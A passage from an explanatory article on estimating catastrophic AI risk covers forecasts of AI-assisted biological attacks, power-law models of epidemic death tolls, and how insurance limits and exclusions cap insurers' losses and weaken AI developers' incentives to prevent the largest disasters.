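Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological attacks but found too little evidence to produce a number. In cybersecurity, they could compare their assumptions with reported breaches and tests on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people a successful attack kills. Experts can refine their judgements and give ranges, but there is no record to check them against.

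The paper therefore assigns no value to the number of attempts or the harm per attack, and concentrates on the chance of success. It sketches a future warning threshold that would apply if AI doubled this chance, allowing for uncertainty, and the improvement came at the stages that still hold attackers back. The estimates needed to apply the threshold don't yet exist, and it would cover only the chance of success, not the size of the worst attack.

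Expert forecasts can fill part of this gap. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models were also in place. OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level on the test when the institute published the survey.

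These forecasts cover only how often such epidemics happen, each killing at least 100,000 people. A model also needs a distribution of death tolls above that minimum. If those tolls followed the power law in the example, the average epidemic would kill about 530,000 people with a ceiling of one million, and about 56 million with a ceiling of eight billion. At a yearly chance of 1.5%, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year with the lower ceiling and 850,000 with the higher one.

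In this calculation, AI multiplies the expected toll by five, while the choice of ceiling multiplies it by more than 100. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether deliberate epidemics would follow this power law. But they show how people who agree on the chance of an attack can still disagree widely about the expected harm. Using the lower ceiling for a contagious pathogen would need a strong justification, such as a proven ability to stop outbreaks early.

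### Insurance limits

An insurance policy usually has a maximum payout, which caps the insurer's losses but is easy to mistake for a ceiling on harm. A $1 billion limit caps the distribution of the insurer's losses at that amount, even though victims can lose more.

Counting each death in the example as a $1,000 loss shows how large the gap can be. Losses then range from $1 million to $8 trillion per event. An insurer with a limit of $1 billion per event would cover the full loss in about 97% of events, but its average payment would be $62 million, about 1% of the average loss of $5.7 billion.

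Laws can set similar limits. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act caps the total that insurers and the government must pay under its programme at $100 billion a year. If terrorist attacks caused $300 billion of insured damage in one year, policyholders would have to bear the other $200 billion unless Congress voted to help them.

Insurers also publish scenarios to test whether they could survive a very bad year. A July 2026 report by AIUC, a company that insures AI systems, includes one such scenario, with a direct loss of $100 billion. Like the Lloyd's scenarios for cyberattacks, it is severe enough to plan for but is not the worst possible loss.

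The money available to pay claims is also limited. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, so an insured loss of $100 billion would equal more than six years of premiums. Insurers protect themselves by lowering their coverage limits and excluding some events. After NotPetya, several insurers refused to pay Merck because they considered the attack an act of war, and Merck sued them. Lloyd's has since required its insurers to exclude some state-backed cyberattacks from standard policies.

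Such exclusions can keep an insurer solvent, but they don't reduce the damage and can even weaken the incentive to prevent it. An AI developer can't pay more than its insurance and its own assets are worth, so a disaster that costs $1 trillion may be no more expensive for the company than one that costs $200 billion. The developer then has little financial reason to spend more to prevent the larger one, and the public bears the extra loss.
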